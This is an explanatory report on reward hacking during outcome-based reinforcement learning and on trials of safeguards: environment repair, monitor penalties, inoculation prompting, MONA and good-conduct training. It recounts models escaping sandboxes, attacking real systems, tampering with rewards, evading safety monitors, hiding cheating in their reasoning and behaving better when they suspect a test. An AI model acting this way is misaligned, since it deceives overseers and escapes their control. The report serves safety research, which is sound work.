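On tasks that no agent could complete within the rules, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox in 70 per cent of Anthropic's runs, and Mythos 5.1 never did. Frequent cheating of this kind is therefore not inevitable in a capable model. But Anthropic trained these models at different times and on different mixtures of environments, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from outcome rewards.

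A low rate of cheating in tests may mean that training has made a model less likely to cheat, that the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, or both. Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of runs when it thinks the work is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 92 per cent of runs, it will cheat in 10 per cent of the other 8 per cent, which gives a measured rate of 0.8 per cent. A model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs whether or not it suspects a test would get the same score.

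Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where it wrote that something about the situation was fake. In 76 per cent of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. The score of 82 per cent may therefore overstate what Mythos 5 would do to a target it believed to be real.

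More realistic tests reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a setup in which none of the tested models could reliably tell test transcripts from records of real use. That result dates from April and doesn't cover models released later in the year. A model that can't reliably tell tests from real work may also still act cautiously when it suspects a test.

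Researchers can test the effect of such beliefs by changing only the evidence a model sees. Anthropic did this by replaying the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading its malicious package. Stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent of replays. Only a direct statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of cases. For Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another of the incidents, evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice refusing access reduced the share of replays in which it contacted the company's systems from 69 to 23 per cent.

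A measured rate also depends on the instructions and software around the model. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software. The number of agents matters too, because at a rate of 0.8 per cent, a batch of 20,000 agents would include about 160 that cheat. In July, a single agent's request for help was enough to start the main message board.

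## Trials of ways to make outcome training safer

The most direct safeguard is to remove shortcuts before an agent finds them. Where that fails, developers can penalise cheating, tell the model that cheating is allowed, reward good steps as well as good results, or mix in training on good conduct.

### Repairing the environment

In the DeepChem task, a developer could add hidden tests that remove three of twelve rows, or none. The patch that always subtracts one would fail these tests and earn no reward. Such tests are easy to write once somebody has noticed what the existing tests miss. Before using an environment for training, developers can look for such problems by having a strong model try to earn the reward without doing the task.

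*Steering RL Training*, an open experiment with the small model Qwen3-4B, measures how much fixing one flaw in the training environment reduces cheating. The model wrote programs to solve problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. In the flawed environment, its program could replace the function that checked the answer. The prompt named that function but didn't mention the flaw. Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in 0.09 per cent of its answers. After 200 updates, it exploited the flaw in 79 per cent of its answers to the evaluation problems. A copy trained on the same problems without the flaw almost never cheated.

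The evidence from a large model is less clear. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments. Before that training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the simulated security exercises. But the researchers compared it with its own starting point, not with a copy trained on repaired versions of the environments, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself rather than from the flaws.

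An agent can earn reward on an impossible task only by taking a shortcut, so developers have reason to delete such tasks. But they can't always tell an impossible task from a hard one, and deleting every task with no successful attempts would remove some that the agent could learn a lot from.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes graders that judge how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. They reward the agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If stopping earned 0.2 on every task, an agent with a 5 per cent chance of solving a hard but sound task would do better to stop, and might never learn to solve it. The reward therefore has to depend on whether the task is broken. Anthropic had a similar problem when early environments that rewarded accepting failure seemed to make its model lazy.

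Repairing training environments also takes time. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the software that runs them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. After the July incidents, it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review in August.

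OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier models have trained without live internet access while teams of strong models keep testing the barriers. These measures contain an agent that misbehaves, but they don't remove the reward for misbehaving.

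A common objection is that agents find new shortcuts as fast as developers close old ones. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that warns of risks from advanced AI, gives the example of the Qwen Team, whose agents tried other commands after the team blocked certain GitHub commands.

An imperfect repair can still greatly slow learning. Suppose it reduces the chance of finding a shortcut from one attempt in 100 to one in 1,000. By the rough threshold from the tool-switching puzzles, a model trained on attempts in groups of eight would then need about 35,000 attempts, rather than 3,600, to have an even chance of learning the shortcut. A large run can easily include that many, so the repair may only delay the problem. Early repairs also matter more than late ones, since the model that Beigi and colleagues studied quickly returned to cheating when they reintroduced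 the flaw.

Recent measurements are consistent with these efforts helping. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent. Models from several other developers cheated in 10 per cent or more. However, the companies changed much more than their training environments, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

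### Penalising the cheating that a monitor finds

Any review will miss some flaws, so developers also use monitors, which are programs or models that check attempts for cheating. During training, a developer can either lower the reward of each attempt the monitor flags (a penalty) or drop the attempt from the update (screening).

Suppose 16 attempts at one task include ten cheats, one honest success and five honest failures. All ten cheats pass the tests, and the monitor catches nine of them. If the penalty equals the reward for passing, a caught cheat scores 0. GRPO then gives these advantages:

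| Use of the monitor | Each caught cheat | The missed cheat | All ten cheats added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.67 | +0.67 | +6.7 |
| Screening | – | +1.58 | +1.6 |
| Penalty | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.8 |

With screening, the update still makes cheating more likely, because the missed cheat passes while most honest attempts fail. The penalty reverses this, but it also gives the missed cheat an advantage of +2.65, the same as the honest success. Training therefore strongly reinforces whatever distinguished the missed cheat from the cheats that were caught. If that was how visible the cheating was, the model learns to cheat less visibly, even if it never tried to hide anything.

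In *Steering RL Training*, penalties reduced cheating more than screening did. With a monitor that was always right, the final cheating rate was about 0 per cent with a penalty and 0.9 per cent with screening. Both models also solved more problems than the model trained without the flaw, which surprised the researchers.

Imperfect monitors often worked too. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, classified only about 80 per cent of attempts correctly during training, but none of the three runs that used it as a penalty learned to cheat. A simulated monitor with 90 per cent accuracy and random errors did worse, with one run in three learning to cheat. A language model judge caught 85 to 95 per cent of the cheating but was right only about half the time overall. It gave some protection as a penalty, but two of three runs learned to cheat when it was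 used to screen attempts.

The judge also flagged a lot of honest work, and the models it monitored learned less about programming. Across all runs, more accurate monitors were associated with better final performance. At the same accuracy, screening reduced performance by 2.3 points less than penalties did.

Simple arithmetic shows how large a penalty has to be. Suppose cheating always passes and honest attempts pass with probability p. The monitor catches a share r of cheats and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts. With a penalty c, a cheat earns 1 − rc on average and an honest attempt earns p − fc, so honesty pays better only if

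c > (1 − p) / (r − f)

For p = 0.1, r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 1.125 times the reward for passing. If the penalty only equaled the reward, cheating would still earn slightly more than not cheating. *Steering RL Training* found this kind of failure in practice, when cheats earned more than the average attempt even after penalties. A larger penalty helps, but it also increases the gain from escaping detection.

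In the runs where the model learned to cheat, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. There were too few such runs to show that the model was learning to evade the monitors. The model wrote its answers without a chain of thought, so the experiment couldn't test how penalties affect reasoning.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2025 by training a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. A monitor model that read the chain of thought caught about 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with about 60 per cent for one that saw only the actions. The researchers then made the reward depend on the monitor's verdict on the reasoning. This prevented some cheating, but the model still cheated in many attempts, and its reasoning no longer revealed it. As with the KL penalty in the UK study, the model could change its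 reasoning without giving up the reward for cheating.

Developers now try to avoid basing rewards on a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. One of its guidelines is that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

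The separation has failed by accident at both companies. Anthropic found that misconfigured software had let some runs train on the chain of thought, and it added technical barriers during the April freeze. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had also graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to a summary in the forum post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*. OpenAI saw no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. A small amount of this training may do little harm, but a model that had learned to hide its reasoning well might also show no clear sign of it.

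Newer tests of monitors give mixed results. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads reasoning as well as actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The company improved its monitoring after studying the incident, so the estimate may be optimistic for an unfamiliar attack. Anthropic ran new monitors that read reasoning on three of its own incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The monitor also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated, which shows that readable reasoning can still mislead a monitor. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

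OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Classifiers check the models' internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to investigators that use more computing power. If staff can't tell within 30 minutes whether a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

A developer can act on an alarm without making it part of the reward, by stopping the run, repairing the environment and returning to an earlier checkpoint. This still selects to some extent for runs that set off fewer alarms. But a few decisions by staff put much less pressure on the model to evade the alarm than a penalty in every update does. Anthropic says it modified the classifier in its training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

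### Giving permission to cheat

In inoculation prompting, developers leave the shortcut available but tell the model in the training prompt that using it is allowed. A model that cheats during training is then following its instructions, so reinforcing the cheating doesn't necessarily teach it to disobey. Developers remove the permission before release. The method takes almost no extra computation and works even when no monitor detects the cheating.

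The largest effect was in Anthropic's November 2025 experiment, where a one-line change to the prompt reduced broader misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model cheated in more than 99 per cent of attempts. Jose and Stastny's result with Llama 3.3 agrees with this.

The UK's AI Security Institute didn't find the same benefit with Olmo 7B. It trained the model six times, each time with a different instruction about cheating, ranging from a ban to a request. The model learned to cheat in all six runs, and learned fastest when asked to cheat. Models trained with inoculation prompts were the most misaligned in the monitoring and framing scenarios.

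This is weak evidence that permission does harm. There was only one run per instruction, and the error bars were wide. If a scenario is repeated 100 times, a measured rate of 18 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 12 to 27 per cent. Differences between random seeds, which were large elsewhere in the same study, add further uncertainty. The inoculation runs also used a KL penalty, which may have kept misalignment low under every instruction, leaving little misalignment for permission to prevent.

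A more serious objection is that the model does learn to cheat, and may continue after the prompt that permits it is removed. *Steering RL Training* measured this by removing the prompt at test time. The prompt gave modest protection, which varied widely between runs. Models from some runs rarely cheated without it, while models from others had learned the behaviour almost completely. The wording that protected best also reduced programming performance the most.

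These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic measured whether cheating spread to other kinds of misconduct, while *Steering RL Training* measured cheating itself. Inoculation therefore seems more useful for limiting the damage from flaws that developers miss than as a substitute for fixing flaws. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who worked with Qi, recommends using it this way while also searching for flaws and monitoring training transcripts.

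*Conditional misalignment* warns that inoculation may only hide misbehaviour behind a trigger. If so, the trigger is likely to be anything that resembles the permission given in training. A user who tells an agent to make the tests pass by whatever means may recreate the training prompt without realising it, so developers also need to test the finished model with such prompts.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving the model a relatively safe motive for cheating before reinforcement learning starts. If the model then cheats, training might strengthen that motive instead of a more dangerous one. The motive could be a desire for a high score, which developers could easily satisfy when the model is in use. The risk is that developers would be creating a model motivated by its score, and would have to rely on that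 desire staying easy to satisfy.

### Rewarding steps that an overseer understands

Outcome rewards also leave the agent's steps unchecked, a weakness that process supervision addresses by giving feedback on each step. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on school mathematics in 2022. Rewarding final answers produced about as many correct answers as supervising the steps, and needed fewer human labels. But sound reasoning required either supervising the steps or using a reward model that imitates such supervision. Their best method reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0 per cent to 3.4 per cent.

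In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to harder problems. They trained one verifier on these labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of many solutions. The verifier trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of the problems, compared with 72 per cent for the one trained on final answers. The experiment tested how well the verifiers chose between finished solutions, so it doesn't show what happens when a model trains against them for a long time.

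Judging each step doesn't by itself prevent multi-step reward hacking, because later rewards still reinforce the early steps that made a cheat possible. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to prevent this. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, not on later rewards. The overseer can still take the future into account by judging whether the step is likely to lead to a good outcome.

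In one of their tasks, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning a reward if the program passes. Suppose the program passes thorough tests half the time and trivial ones 95 per cent of the time. An overseer who reads the tests scores the thorough ones 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.2.

| Choice in the first step | Expected later reward | Overseer's approval | Ordinary training reinforces | MONA reinforces |
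|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Trivial tests | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.2 |

In the experiment, ordinary training led the model to write tests that were too easy, because trivial tests make the second step easier. MONA avoided this by giving the first step no credit for what happens in the second, which favours thorough tests. The second step still earns the reward for passing, so the model also learns to write working programs. The overseer only had to recognise good tests, without knowing about this cheat in advance.

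An agent trained with MONA can't learn a long plan whose value the overseer fails to see. Suppose an odd-looking first step would raise the chance of really fixing a bug from 50 to 90 per cent, but the overseer gives it an approval of 0.1 and the usual first step 0.7. Ordinary training could discover the better plan by trial and error, but MONA would train the agent to avoid it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation because a plan nobody understands may also be a cheat. A more capable overseer, such as a person assisted by other models, would miss fewer good plans.

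MONA doesn't prevent cheating that fits within one step. If an agent can edit a file and corrupt the tests in the same command, the immediate reward still favours the cheat unless the overseer objects. The agent can also learn to exploit the overseer's approval, as it can any learned reward. An agent that takes 130 turns would need 130 judgements per attempt instead of one. The published experiments used two-step language tasks and small grid worlds, so it is unknown how much ability agents would lose on long software tasks. The graders that OpenAI describes are a less strict alternative. They assess how the agent worked, but the final reward can still reinforce a long plan.

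### Whether good conduct in chat carries over

Developers also train models to be honest and considerate, using human preferences or examples of good character. They can do this before or after training on outcomes, or alternate between the two. They hope a model with good values will ignore a shortcut even when the verifier would reward it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains why emergent misalignment gives some reason for this hope. If training a model narrowly to write insecure code can make it behave worse in general, then training it narrowly on good conduct might make it behave better in general. But the essay also discusses a model that Anthropic deliberately made flawed, and its good conduct stayed in one kind of situation and its bad conduct in another.

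Qi and colleagues found that this model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader. In ordinary conversation, for example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. In tests with a clear grader, it tried to satisfy the grader by giving advice on making biological weapons. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. They found no sign that it aimed to preserve itself or sabotage research. Normal alignment tests would therefore have revealed little of the problem.

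A related experiment changed only what a model believed about its grader, which is the kind of test needed to separate reward-seeking from habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then measured

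grader gap = rate of the style when graders reward it − rate when graders reward the opposite

If one copy used the style in 70 per cent of its programs and the other in 20 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Because the two parties always disagree, the model can't get a high grade just by assuming everyone wants the same thing.

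Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap grew as reinforcement learning progressed, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, stayed near zero. They also measured a version of GPT-OSS 120B that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

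The same dependence appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. Beliefs about what graders rewarded had much more effect on whether the late checkpoint kept its promise than on whether the early one did. Such a model could score well on a test of honesty because it thinks the test rewards honesty. Penalties may change what a model thinks graders want without making it care about anything else. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the result shows what outcome training can produce on its own rather than how OpenAI's released models behave.

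Training for good conduct therefore probably has to include long tasks with tools, obstacles and graders. An Anthropic experiment supports this. A copy of Mythos 5 trained with additional environments during reinforcement learning showed less biased reasoning than the released model. OpenAI is building environments in which agents must stay within their permissions after finding exposed passwords or meeting persuasive peers. It also found that tests designed before release can miss failures that occur only in long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing new kinds of failure, then used those failures to build further tests and training before restoring limited access.

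The order of training may also matter. If character training comes first, thousands of later updates on outcomes could erode its effects. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* used AI agents to develop training that corrects alignment problems, but did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
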